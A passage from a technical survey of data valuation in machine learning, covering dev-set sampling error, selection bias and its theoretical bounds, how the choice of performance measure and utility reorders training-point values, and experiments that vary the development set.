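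The real error is also much smaller than the bound, because adding one training point changes the model's answer on only a few cases. The two utilities in a marginal contribution therefore have nearly the same sampling error, and most of it cancels. The remaining error can still be larger than the point's value. For example, a point might have a value of 0.03 on 3% of cases, −0.03 on 2%, and zero on the rest. Its true value is 0.0003 and its standard deviation across cases is 0.0067, so with 200 dev examples the standard error is 0.00047. About one dev set in five would give this mildly useful point a negative score, and an analyst who deletes everything below zero would delete it. It would take about 2,000 dev examples to reduce the standard error to half the point's true value.

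The numbers in this example are invented, but Jahagirdar and colleagues also attribute the unstable rankings in their experiments to values so close together that a small error can reorder the points.

### Why the best-looking points are partly lucky

The standard error applies to a point the analyst picked before seeing its score, but in data valuation the analyst looks at all the scores and then acts on the extreme ones.

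Suppose the analyst marks a point as harmful only if its value is more than two standard errors below zero. Among 1,000 points that have no effect, the analyst would mark about 23 by chance. Keeping the probability of any false mark to 5% requires a margin of about 3.9 standard errors, which is 0.0018 when the standard error is 0.00047. At that margin, a point would have to do six times as much harm as the average point does good to have an even chance of being marked.

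Picking the best points has the same difficulty. Suppose all 1,000 points have a true value of 0.0003, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error as before. The 100 highest-scoring points would then have an average score of about 0.0011, nearly four times their true value.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), the size of the effect follows from two quantities: the standard deviation $s$ of the candidates' true values and the standard deviation $e$ of the errors that differ between candidates. If both are normal,

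$$\text{expected true advantage} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{measured advantage},$$

where "advantage" means the winner's lead over the average candidate. With $s = 0.0003$ and $e = 0.00047$, the fraction is 0.29, so 71% of the apparent advantage is luck.

A ranking can still be useful when its scores are overstated. Under the same assumptions, the top 100 points would be better than average by about 54% as much as the top 100 in a perfect ranking. The overstatement matters more to someone who reports dev-set accuracy as the result, or pays contributors according to their scores, than to an analyst who only wants a better training set.

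Hu and Tang measured the effect in a different setting, where language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of tasks. With 16 tasks in that set, the final score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 fresh tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Each round had only four candidates, whereas data valuation chooses among far more, though most of those produce similar models. The figures therefore show that small selection sets are risky, but they don't provide an estimate of the gap in data valuation.

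The simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomised experiments, show that the bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the candidates are nearly tied. Valuing thousands of training points against a few hundred dev examples tends to meet all three conditions. Similar training points also tend to be overvalued together, because their scores come from the same dev examples. One unusual dev image can push a whole cluster of similar web pictures up the ranking.

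### How many dev examples a guarantee takes

A standard calculation puts a limit on how far selection can mislead. It begins with a single subset that the analyst fixed without looking at the dev set. The model trained on it gets each dev example right or wrong, and its dev accuracy is an average of $m$ independent results between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average is too high by $\epsilon$ or more:

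$$P\left(u_D(S) - u_P(S) \ge \epsilon\right) \le e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

If the analyst chooses among $M$ subsets, any of them could be the one that got lucky. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the union bound. Therefore

$$P\left(\text{some } S \text{ has } u_D(S) - u_P(S) \ge \epsilon\right) \le M e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

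Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $\epsilon$ gives

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, no subset's dev accuracy exceeds its population accuracy by more than $\epsilon$, so the limit also holds for whichever subset the analyst chooses. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derives this result for prediction rules in general and shows that the bound depends on the number of candidates $M$ only through $\ln M$. A thousand candidates therefore loosen the bound only slightly, but the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the training set, so even its logarithm is large.

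There are about $6 \times 10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 training points out of 1,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is 322. The table compares choosing freely among these subsets with two more limited uses of the dev set, at 95% confidence.

| Use of the dev set | Candidates | Largest gap with 200 dev examples | Dev examples for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one subset fixed beforehand | 1 | 0.09 | 600 |
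| Choosing a cut-off on a ranking fixed beforehand | 1,000 | 0.16 | 2,000 |
| Choosing any 100 of 1,000 points | $6 \times 10^{139}$ | 0.90 | 65,000 |

A gap of 0.90 guarantees almost nothing, because a subset with a dev accuracy of 95% could have a true accuracy of 5%. In the skin case, choosing whether to keep each of the 1,155 pictures allows $2^{1155}$ subsets. With 400 dev images, the formula then gives a gap just above 1, which is more than two accuracies can differ by.

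The 0.16 for choosing a cut-off is much better, but it applies only if the ranking comes from somewhere other than those 200 examples, such as a second dev set. A ranking based on the same examples has already adapted to them before the analyst chooses the cut-off.

Real gaps are likely to be much smaller than these worst-case guarantees allow. The union bound treats every subset as a separate chance to be misled, although two subsets that share 99 of their 100 points usually produce nearly the same model. It also allows for a search through every subset, which no valuation method carries out. In the skin case, accuracy on fresh images rose by 8 percentage points, although the calculation could not have guaranteed any improvement.

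The textbook gives an example of severe overfitting in which the task is to predict from students' ID numbers whether their birthdays fall on odd or even dates, using data on at most half of the students. If every possible rule is allowed, one of them fits all the observed students perfectly. It does no better than chance on the rest, so its overall error rate is at least 25%. Data selection overfits nearly this badly only if training on different subsets can produce almost any pattern of answers on the dev set, which is more plausible for a flexible model with a large and varied training set than for a simple model.

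### A lower bound for linear models

The union bound gives a number of dev examples that is enough, but perhaps fewer would do. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *DAVED*, approach the question from the other side, with a lower bound on the error. They consider a data market in which a buyer has a limited budget and a platform picks the sellers' data that minimise loss on the dev set. Let $\hat w$ be that selection and $w^*$ the one with the lowest expected loss on the buyer's test data. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two losses, averaged over test inputs. For linear regression with $d$ features, Lu and colleagues state that, whatever training algorithm the platform uses, there is some case in which

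$$\Delta \ge \frac{c\,\sigma^2 d}{m},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Their formal theorem has these conditions:

- Dev and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution.
- All inputs, including the training inputs, lie within a distance $R$ of the origin.
- Labels are a linear function of the features plus independent noise, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$.
- The loss is squared error, and the platform finds the selection with the lowest dev loss within the budget.
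- The worst case ranges over the rule that produces the labels and over the training inputs.
- The result holds with probability at least $1 - \exp(-c_1 m/R^2)$. Lu and colleagues don't give the values of $c$ and $c_1$.

A second part of the theorem shows that the rate holds for a particular set of test inputs, not only on average over them, if the inputs are not too heavy-tailed. The informal version of the theorem also assumes that the training data come from the same distribution as the test inputs.

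The rate $\sigma^2 d/m$ is also roughly the excess error of a least-squares model trained on $m$ examples, when $m$ is well above $d$. Lu and colleagues conclude that selection by dev loss can do as badly as throwing away the training data and training on the dev set alone. With 200 dev examples, the rate is a tenth of the noise variance for 20 features, which may be tolerable, but three-quarters for 150 features. This at least suggests a low-compute check for any valuation project, which is to train a model on the dev set alone and see whether a model trained on the selected data beats it.

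The proof also relies on assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. The available subsets must be able to produce a wide range of fitted models. Lu and colleagues assume this holds when the training set is large enough, but an algorithm that ignores its data produces the same model from every subset, so no selection is worse than any other. The dev inputs must also vary in every direction that the test inputs do, which requires at least $d$ dev examples. Some of Lu and colleagues' experiments use 100 dev examples and image embeddings with 512 features, so the proof doesn't cover them.

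A more serious limitation is that the proof takes the models that the subsets can produce as given, and counts only the dev labels as evidence about which model is right. If the training labels follow the same rule as the dev labels, they are evidence too. A buyer who could afford 100,000 correctly labelled points could train on all of them and have an excess error of about $\sigma^2 d/100{,}000$, however small the dev set. The bound is therefore most relevant when the dev labels are nearly the only ones anyone can trust. This is often true of expert-annotated dev sets, because people collect them when they doubt the training labels.

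Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, prove a lower bound that doesn't have this limitation. All their data, training and dev, come from one distribution, and every label is correct. For any learning algorithm and any way of selecting a fraction $\lambda$ of the $n$ training examples, with $\lambda$ below one third, some classification problem makes the expected error rate at least

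$$\frac{\lambda\left(\tfrac13 - \lambda\right)^2}{264}\cdot\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

The hard problems have about as many rare types of case as training examples, and only some types matter at test time. Someone who knew which types mattered could train on a small subset and do very well. A dev set that is small compared with the training set provides no information about most of the types, so the selector discards examples that turn out to matter. Training on all the data works well in these problems, so the damage comes from discarding examples.

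The key factor in the formula, $n/(n+m)$, becomes small only when the dev set is much larger than the training set. This agrees with the union bound. Inane and colleagues note that about $\lambda n/\epsilon^2$ dev examples are enough to reduce the loss from imperfect selection to $\epsilon$, and this number also grows in proportion to $n$.

The numbers are of little practical use. The first factor is never more than about 0.00002, so the guaranteed error is at most 0.002 percentage points. For a selector that keeps a tenth of the data, the construction also needs a problem with $2^{35}$ classes (about 34 billion). The theorem shows that no selection method can avoid this growth on every problem, but it gives no reason to expect it in a project with ten classes.

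### Scores, pretrained models and low dimension

Most people who use data values score each point and keep the top of the ranking, rather than searching for the subset with the lowest dev loss. Lu and colleagues argue that ranking also implicitly minimises dev loss, but the two methods can select very different subsets. For example, a search over whole subsets would avoid the near-duplicates that can fill the top of a ranking. Ranking is a weaker form of optimisation, so it should fit the dev set less closely, which can help or hurt.

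Ranking points by influence score can also leave far fewer possible outcomes. An influence score depends on the dev set only through the gradient of the dev loss, which has one number per model parameter. As this gradient changes, the ranking changes only when two training points swap places, which limits how many rankings different dev sets can produce. For 1,000 training points and a model with five parameters, there are at most about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The guaranteed gap depends on the logarithm of this number, which is only 50, so the gap for the top 100 points with 200 dev examples falls from 0.90 to 0.36. The advantage disappears at a little over 30 parameters, where the limit on the number of rankings exceeds the number of ways to choose 100 points, so this argument gives no protection for a neural network.

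Choosing only a cut-off avoids the dependence on $d$. *Aggregation for Gaussian regression* (2007) gives the best possible rates for combining $M$ fixed predictors in regression. Picking one of them adds an excess squared error of order $(\ln M)/m$, while combining them with any weights adds one of order $M/m$. If an analyst has a ranking from another source and trains a model at each of 1,000 cut-offs, picking the best one adds an error of about $6.9\,\sigma^2/m$, ignoring constants. With 100 features, that is about a fourteenth of $\sigma^2 d/m$. In a related result from *Model selection and minimax estimation in generalized linear models* (2014), the excess error grows with $\ln M$ or with the rank of the data (the number of independent directions in which they vary), whichever is smaller, so it stays small even for a very long list of candidates if the data vary in only a few directions.

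Lu and colleagues extend their approach to pretrained models by treating them as linear in a set of fixed features, which can be embeddings or the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters. They acknowledge that this may be a poor approximation in general, but cite evidence that it describes the fine-tuning of pretrained models well. If it does, the lower bound might carry over, with $d$ as the number of features.

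Taken literally, the result predicts implausibly large errors for large models. Min and colleagues tuned 42 million parameters, so with gradient features and 1,000 dev examples $d/m$ would be 42,000, and the excess error would be 42,000 times the noise variance. The proof also doesn't apply when $m$ is smaller than $d$. The worst case includes labelling rules that depend strongly on directions in which the inputs hardly vary, but a pretrained model is useful because the answer usually depends on a few prominent directions in its features.

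A better guide is the effective dimension, which counts each direction according to how much the data vary in it. For a regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large coefficients (a different $\lambda$ from the fraction of data kept), one common definition is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the features in direction $j$. Suppose an embedding has 512 directions, 10 of them with a variance of 1 and the other 502 with a variance of 0.001. With a penalty of 0.1, the effective dimension is about 14. With 200 dev examples, $d_{\text{eff}}/m$ is 0.07, compared with 2.56 for the full dimension.

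The penalty also makes the model miss anything that depends on the 502 weak directions. If a rare disease shows up only in those directions, the model won't detect it and the data values won't reflect it. The lower effective dimension makes overfitting less of a worry for common cases, but the dev set still needs examples of rare ones.

### How small errors become large ones

It may seem odd that a data value can have an error of 0.00047 while the error after selection can be many percentage points. The difference comes from how the individual errors add up. If an analyst picks 100 of the 1,000 points at random, some of their scores are too high and others too low. With independent errors, the total for the 100 points is typically off by about 0.005, or half a percentage point of accuracy. If the analyst picks the 100 highest scores instead, and all the points have the same true value, the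 total is too high by about 0.083. The individual errors are no larger than before, but the selection has collected the ones that point upwards. (The total is the credit given to those points within the full training set, so it isn't the accuracy of a model trained on them alone.)

The same thing happens with the features of a linear model. Noise in $m$ dev labels contributes a small error, about $\sigma^2/m$, in each independent direction. A selection that fits the dev set as closely as possible can fit the noise in all $d$ directions at once, and the errors add up to $\sigma^2 d/m$. The bound of Jahagirdar and colleagues does not depend on $d$ because it concerns one training point, chosen in advance.

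The most direct way to avoid this bias is to measure the result on examples that played no part in the selection. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners*, methods that separated selection from measurement had a bias close to zero, but they had to use smaller samples. For a project with 400 expert labels, an even split leaves 200 for valuation, which raises the standard error of every data value by about 41%. The other 200 can then be used to test the chosen subset as a single fixed candidate, with a guarantee that its measured and true performance differ by at most 0.09.

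## Analyses of how the performance measure changes the ranking

More expert labels reduce sampling error, but the analyst still has to choose how to turn a model's right and wrong answers into a single number. Accuracy and F1 can rank the same training points very differently even when the models, dev examples and expert labels are identical. Tamine et al. and Diehl and Wilson study this problem by keeping the dev examples fixed and changing other parts of the utility function. The changes in ranking they find are therefore in addition to any that a different set of dev examples would cause.

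### Performance measures as directions

For a two-class problem, let $t(S)$ be the share of dev examples that are positive and that the model trained on $S$ calls positive. Let $q(S)$ be the share that the model calls positive, rightly or wrongly. If a share $b$ of the dev examples is positive, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - b + 2t - q, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{t}{b}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2t}{b+q}.$$

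Recall is the share of actual positives that the model classifies as positive. Because semivalues are linear, a training point's value under accuracy is twice its value under $t$, minus its value under $q$. The constant $1-b$ drops out because adding a training point doesn't change it.

Tamine and colleagues plot each training point on a plane, with its values under $t$ and $q$ as coordinates, and call the resulting set of points the data set's spatial signature. Each utility is a direction on this plane, with $(2,-1)$ for accuracy and $(1,0)$ for recall. A utility ranks the training points by their projections onto its direction. Multiplying a utility by a positive number leaves its direction and its ranking unchanged.

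Take two training points, with values in percentage points:

| | Value under $t$ | Value under $q$ | Score for accuracy, $2t-q$ | Score for recall, $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.4** |
| B | 0.1 | −0.1 | **0.3** | 0.1 |

Adding A makes the model classify more cases as positive, and two-thirds of the extra positive predictions are correct. Adding B makes it classify slightly fewer cases as positive but still find a few more true positives. B ranks first for accuracy and A for recall. The recall direction lies along the horizontal axis, and the accuracy direction points 26.6° below it. The two training points tie in the direction $(7,-3)$, which is 23.2° below the axis, so a turn of just over 3.4° from accuracy towards recall puts A ahead of B.

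The robustness measure $R_p$ extends this to a whole data set. Every pair of training points has its own tie direction, along with the exact opposite of that direction. Starting from a utility direction $\alpha$, let $\rho_p(\alpha)$ be the smallest angle, turning either way, at which $p$ pairs have changed order. Then

$$R_p = \frac{\text{average of } \rho_p(\alpha) \text{ over all directions}}{\pi/4}.$$

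The denominator is 45°, the largest average possible, which occurs when all the points lie on one line. Every pair then ties at the same two opposite directions, and a random direction is on average 45° from the nearer one. An $R_p$ close to 1 therefore means that the ranking usually survives a large change of utility, and an $R_p$ close to 0 means that a small change reorders many pairs. Once the analyst has the values under $t$ and $q$, calculating $R_p$ requires no more training.

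$R_p$ is a limited guide to practice because it averages over all directions, including ones nobody would use because they reward false positives. It also doesn't guarantee that two particular measures agree. If all the points lie on one line, $R_p$ is 1, but two utilities on opposite sides of the shared tie direction give exactly reversed rankings.

### Accuracy compared with F1

Tamine and colleagues took eight public two-class data sets and drew 100 training examples and 50 test examples from each, using the test examples as a dev set. They trained logistic regressions and used the same random orders of training points for every measure, so that neither the models nor the sampling could explain a difference in ranking. They then compared the rankings under accuracy and F1 using the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, if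 there are no ties. These are averages over five estimates:

| Data set | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Heart | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 |

On Breast, switching between accuracy and F1 hardly changes the ranking. On Credit, the two measures rank nearly three-quarters of pairs in opposite order with Shapley values, but only about 7% with Banzhaf values.

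Accuracy and F1 rankings can be negatively correlated because the two measures treat extra positive predictions differently, even though both reward correct answers. Suppose 20% of dev examples are positive, and a model finds a quarter of them, with half of its positive predictions correct. Adding a training point raises the share of positive predictions by one percentage point, and 30% of the extra predictions are correct. Accuracy falls from 80% to 79.6%, while F1 rises from 33.3% to 34.2%. The two rankings can therefore run in opposite directions if many training points mainly affect how often the model predicts "positive".

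Tamine and colleagues may have added to this effect by setting each model's cut-off so that its share of positive calls matched the share of positive labels in its training data. That share must have varied between subsets, because otherwise $q$ would have been constant and accuracy and F1 would have ranked the points identically. If the share followed the mix of labels in each subset, adding a positive training example would have raised the number of positive calls almost automatically.

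The results also come from only 50 dev examples per data set. The standard errors are at most 0.04, but they account only for randomness in sampling subsets. Another 50 examples from the same source might give a different correlation, so the table is good evidence that large disagreements occur but weak evidence of how often they happen.

The geometry also doesn't apply directly to F1, because F1 isn't a weighted sum of $t$ and $q$. Tamine and colleagues replace F1 with a linear approximation around a model that makes no positive calls. That approximation is $2t/b$, or twice the recall, so F1 and recall become the same utility in the geometry. In a separate check, they found that the approximation put no more than about 2% of pairs in the wrong order. If that were true of the main results, the accuracy ranking would correlate almost equally with the F1 and recall rankings. On Titanic, however,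 the Shapley ranking under accuracy has a correlation of −0.19 with the F1 ranking and 0.77 with the recall ranking, so the 2% figure and these correlations can't describe the same rankings. The explanation of the table's correlations in terms of directions depends on the approximation, though the correlations themselves don't.

### Why Banzhaf values are usually steadier

Tamine and colleagues prove that a semivalue's weights on subset sizes can affect how closely its values under $t$ and $q$ correlate. They measure alignment at each subset size, meaning whether the points that raise $t$ most also raise $q$ most. The overall correlation depends on these alignments, with each size counting in proportion to the square of its weight in the semivalue. On Titanic, alignment is strongest at middle sizes, where Banzhaf's weight is concentrated. On Breast, alignment is high at every size, and all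 the semivalues give steady rankings.

The proof assumes that contributions to $t$ at one subset size are uncorrelated with contributions to $q$ at another. Tamine and colleagues tested this assumption on two data sets, Breast and Titanic, and found it approximately true on both.

The closer alignment brings the points nearer to a single line, which raises $R_p$. For 100 points, swapping 500 pairs lowers the Kendall correlation by about 0.2. On Titanic, $R_{500}$ is 0.058 for Shapley and 0.44 for Banzhaf, so the average turn needed to swap 500 pairs is about 3° for Shapley and 20° for Banzhaf. On Credit, it is about 4° for Shapley and 37° for Banzhaf.

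Pol is the exception in the accuracy-F1 comparison, although Banzhaf still has the higher $R_{500}$ there (0.19 against 0.09). A ranking can be more stable over all directions and still change more between two particular measures, so someone choosing between accuracy and F1 should compare those two rankings directly.

The Banzhaf advantage also disappears for log loss, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. Between accuracy and log loss (with its sign reversed so that higher is better), the Banzhaf correlations range from −0.53 on CPU to 0.38 on Credit. The Shapley correlations are higher than the Banzhaf ones on five of the eight data sets. Log loss falls outside the two-dimensional picture because it depends on the model's probabilities as well as its predicted classes.

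For comparison, Tamine and colleagues kept accuracy as the measure and replaced logistic regression with a small neural network. On four data sets, the Shapley rankings from the two models had Spearman correlations (correlations between the ranks) of 0.62 to 0.82. They conclude that the learning algorithm matters less than the performance measure. That is clearly true on Titanic, where the Spearman correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings is −0.20. But on Breast, the correlation was 0.62 after changing the model and 0.99 after changing the measure to F1. On Heart and Wind, the two changes had similar effects.

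### When the measure is a stated priority

Sometimes the utility combines goals that somebody has to weigh against each other. A developer of a language model may want it to be helpful, meaning that it follows users' instructions well, and harmless, meaning that it refuses unsafe requests or handles them safely. The developer can set a weight $\nu$ between 0 and 1 and use

$$u_\nu = \nu\,u_{\text{helpful}} + (1-\nu)\,u_{\text{harmless}}.$$

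Because value is linear in the utility, each training example's value is a weighted average of its values for helpfulness and harmlessness, with the same weights as the utility. Suppose example P has a value of 0.3 for helpfulness and −0.1 for harmlessness, while Q has 0.1 and 0.2. They tie when the weight on helpfulness, $\nu$, is 0.6, and P ranks higher when $\nu$ is larger. The geometry is exact in this case because the utility is a weighted sum.

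The ranking should then change when priorities change, but this can be expensive. Tamine and colleagues point out that a developer who trains on only the top-ranked examples may have to select and train again each time. The developer could anticipate this from a low $R_p$ before the first training run.

How often this happens depends on how much the goals conflict. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) finds that the weight changes that make a model more helpful are moderately similar to those that make it more harmless, and that the trade-off between the two goals is small. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) studies models that score a language model's answers. Those trained for one goal mostly do best on tests of that goal, but the harmlessness-trained model beats the helpfulness-trained one on helpfulness tests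 that penalise answers that only look helpful. The value of harmlessness data for helpfulness may therefore depend on which test of helpfulness the developer uses.

Tamine and colleagues use helpfulness and harmlessness only as an illustration. They tested trade-offs between pairs of standard measures, such as mean squared error and mean absolute error for regression, or accuracy and class-averaged recall for multiclass problems. $R_{500}$ was at least 0.5 for every pair, far above the Shapley figures for two-class measures. This is weak evidence about goals that truly compete, because most of these measures are close substitutes. On a fixed dev set, mean squared error and $R^2$ (the share of variance the model explains) carry the same information, apart from sign and scale.

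In *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) value whole sources of human preference data under several reward models and find that a source's contribution varies with the reward model. Shapley values for five sources would normally require a model for each of the 31 non-empty combinations. They instead train one model per source and reconstruct the scores for every combination by adding up the changes in the log-probabilities of answers. Switching to another reward model then requires no new training, but the reconstruction is exact only if training reaches its theoretical optimum.

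### Choices that the task leaves open

Diehl and Wilson look at decisions with no obvious connection to the analyst's goal. They identify three kinds of ambiguity in the utility function.

Small-subset ambiguity means that two utilities can agree on every subset above a certain size but differ on smaller ones, where the model has very little training data. An example is the regression that has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. In their experiments, Diehl and Wilson gave every subset below a threshold the same utility as having no data, and varied the threshold up to a tenth of the data set's size.

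Score-transformation ambiguity arises because any strictly increasing function of a performance score ranks models in the same order but can rank training points differently, since data values depend on the size of each improvement. Mean squared error and its square root, for example, give the same ranking of models but can give different rankings of training points. If point A lowers the mean squared error from 100 to 81 in one subset and point B lowers it from 9 to 1 in another, A's improvement is larger in squared error, at 19 against 8, but B's is larger after taking square roots, at 2 against 1.

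Cost-ratio ambiguity applies when nobody knows exactly how bad a false alarm is. Diehl and Wilson use a measure called net benefit,

$$\mathrm{NB} = T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F,$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the model's true-positive and false-positive rates. They varied $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6, which raises the penalty on $F$ from 1 to 1.5 times the reward for $T$. That is a modest range for a cost that people often guess.

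They tested these choices on three classification and two regression tasks, changing one kind of choice at a time. To study payments, they scaled the Shapley values so that the average training point received one unit. On a credit data set, the median point's payment differed by about 5 units between its best and worst small-subset thresholds, and by as much as 15 for some points. The size of a unit depends on the total performance gain over a model with no data, so 5 units might be a small amount of performance. But when a fixed sum of money is shared out, 5 units is five times the average payment for a point.

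Data cleaning was less sensitive to the choice of utility. Under a rule that drops the lowest-ranked 10% of points, the choice determined whether a point was dropped for 2% to 5% of the whole data set, across all the data sets and kinds of ambiguity. If there are only two candidate utilities, each point that leaves the lowest tenth is replaced by another, so 2% to 5% of points corresponds to between a tenth and a quarter of the deletions. Most points are well above the cut-off under every candidate utility, although a typical point's rank can still change a lot.

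Banzhaf rankings changed much less than Shapley rankings when Diehl and Wilson varied how they treated small subsets, because Banzhaf gives those subsets almost no weight. The two methods were about equally unstable under the other two kinds of ambiguity.

### How a valuator could favour a group

If several utilities are defensible, the person calculating the values can choose the one that most benefits a favoured group. Diehl and Wilson prove that this is often easy. With a short list of candidate utilities, that person can calculate the values under each and report the set that gives the group the largest total.

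With small subsets, there can be many candidates. For example, two possible treatments for each of 10 subset sizes make 1,024 combinations. But the group's total value is the sum of a separate part for each subset size, so the valuator can choose the better treatment for each size independently. This takes 20 comparisons instead of 1,024.

Cost ratios are even easier to exploit. A group's total changes linearly with the penalty $p/(1-p)$, so it is always largest at one end of the allowed range. Suppose the first group's data add 0.10 to the true-positive rate and 0.06 to the false-positive rate, while the second group's data add 0.06 and 0.01. With a penalty of 1, the totals are 0.04 and 0.05, and the first group gets 44% of the payment. With a penalty of 1.5, the totals are 0.01 and 0.045, and its share falls to 18%. The valuator can cause this shift without changing any data or labels,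 and can defend either penalty as a reasonable estimate.

Diehl and Wilson also tried this on 100 random groups per data set, each containing a tenth of the points. The choice of utility changed the groups' totals too, so gains for some members did not simply cancel losses for others. An honest valuator can use the same search to report each contributor's highest and lowest value. To prevent abuse, Diehl and Wilson suggest that the parties agree on the utility, that valuators record how they chose it, or that regulators limit the acceptable choices. The parties would need to agree before anyone has seen the values.

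### Whether a deliberate goal answers the objection

Defenders of data valuation can reply that values are supposed to depend on the goal. A clinic worried about missed melanomas should value training images differently from one trying to reduce unnecessary biopsies, and a method that ranked the images identically for both would be less useful. *On the Usage of Gaussian Process for Efficient Data Valuation* (2025) treats the utility function as the easiest place for practitioners to apply expert knowledge. Tian and colleagues add that utilities in machine learning come from particular tasks and models, so negative results about arbitrary functions don't necessarily apply to them.

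In *P-Shapley*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) chose utilities based on the predicted probability of the correct label to separate clean data from noisy data. For example, before a certain training point is added, a model gives the correct labels of four dev examples probabilities of 60%, 30%, 70% and 60%. Afterwards, the probabilities are 80%, 30%, 70% and 80%. Accuracy is 75% both times, so the point's marginal contribution to accuracy is zero. If the utility is the average probability of the correct label, the contribution is 0.10. Squaring each probability before averaging gives more credit for gains at high confidence and raises the contribution to 0.14. An analyst can test directly whether these utilities separate clean from noisy data by planting wrong labels and checking whether the mislabeled points rank near the bottom.

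The reply is convincing when the priority is known, such as an agreed balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, or a preference for recall over accuracy when missed cases are the main concern. It justifies a choice between accuracy and F1 only if the analyst has a reason to prefer one for the task. It only partly justifies a choice of cost ratio, because a clinic may want to weigh false alarms against missed cases and still be unsure whether the right penalty is 1 or 1.5.

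The model's goal gives little guidance on how to score small subsets. In the example of a regression on 1,000 records, nobody plans to use a model trained on 80 of them. The goal also doesn't settle the choice between squared error and its square root, unless someone can say how much each improvement is worth. Diehl and Wilson (2025) make the general point in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation* that many of the decisions in a valuation lie outside the learning task.

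Leave-one-out avoids both problems if the analyst needs only a ranking. It never uses small subsets, and it compares every removal with the same full model, so a strictly increasing transformation of the score can't change the order. However, its rankings are very unstable when training is noisy, as in Wang and Jia's CIFAR-10 experiment.

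## Experiments that change the development set and recompute the values

Two teams that use the same training data, model and performance measure can still get different data values if their dev sets differ. A dev set can be flawed because it is an unlucky sample from the right population, contains the wrong kinds of cases, or has some wrong labels. Collecting more examples in the same way reliably fixes only the first problem.

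Much of the direct evidence comes from four small experiments by Jahagirdar and colleagues, who changed the dev set and recalculated the values.

### Five dev sets from one source

Jahagirdar and colleagues valued 1,000 records from the Census data, which is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They drew five separate development sets of 200 records from the same pool and calculated Data Shapley and KNN-Shapley values against each. Many records had a positive value under one development set and a negative value under another. The values of correctly labelled records changed as much as those of mislabelled ones. The ranking also changed, so an analyst deleting the lowest-ranked records would have removed different ones depending on the development set.

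Sampling theory predicts roughly this. The mildly useful point in the earlier example helps on 3% of cases and hurts on 2%, so its score would be negative on about one in five dev sets of 200 cases and exactly zero on about one in ten. Over five dev sets, the chance of at least one negative score is about 70%. Data Shapley values also contain Monte Carlo error, which can look like an effect of the dev set unless the analyst reuses the same random orders. But KNN-Shapley values are exact, and they changed as well.

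Unstable values don't necessarily produce worse models, because swapping one record for another of nearly the same value makes little difference. Jahagirdar and colleagues give some idea of this in another comparison on the Census data, where they calculated Banzhaf values with two utilities, one based on a dev set and the other on cross-validation within the training data. The dev-set values detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.59 and the cross-validation values with 0.88, but models trained with these values as weights had similar accuracy, at 79.2% and 80.6% respectively.

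The way missing data is handled can also reorder the points. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A Case for Data Valuation Transparency via DValCards*, deleted entries from nine complete tabular data sets and compared 12 ways of dealing with the gaps. In one data set with 30% missing, dropping the affected columns and predicting the missing entries from the other columns produced Shapley rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.32, which means that about a third of all pairs changed order. Some of that may be Monte Carlo error, but an analyst who sees values change between two projects can attribute the change to the dev set only if everything else stayed the same.

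### Larger dev sets

In their second experiment, Jahagirdar and colleagues used KNN-Shapley with dev sets of different sizes to look for wrong labels among 1,000 credit card records. Detection improved as the dev set grew.

The number of examples needed depends on what the method has to learn from them. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) tested this on images with "complementary" labels, each of which names a class the image does not belong to. Such labels are quick to collect, but a wrong one names the image's true class, which teaches the model to reject the right answer. A quarter of the labels in the experiment were wrong.

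The test compared two methods that match training images to dev images. TW-LAVA, a light adaptation of LAVA, compares each group of training images that share a label with each class in the dev set, so it needs enough dev images to describe whole classes. CAVA only checks whether a training image's label is the class that the most similar dev images suggest. Mai and colleagues flagged the lowest-scoring quarter of the images, reused the flagged labels as ordinary ones, and trained a model:

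| Data set and method | Flagged labels that were wrong, 200 dev images | Same, 2,000 dev images | Model accuracy, 200 dev images | Same, 2,000 dev images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TW-LAVA | 91.5% | 95.5% | 84.9% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CAVA | 99.2% | 99.3% | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-20, TW-LAVA | 72.3% | 78.5% | 52.3% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-20, CAVA | 93.1% | 95.5% | 73.2% | 75.3% |

CAVA with 200 dev images did better than TW-LAVA with 2,000, so a better method can help more than ten times as many labels. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap between KAIROS and LAVA on film reviews, where LAVA also needed more dev examples to give consistent results across repeated runs.

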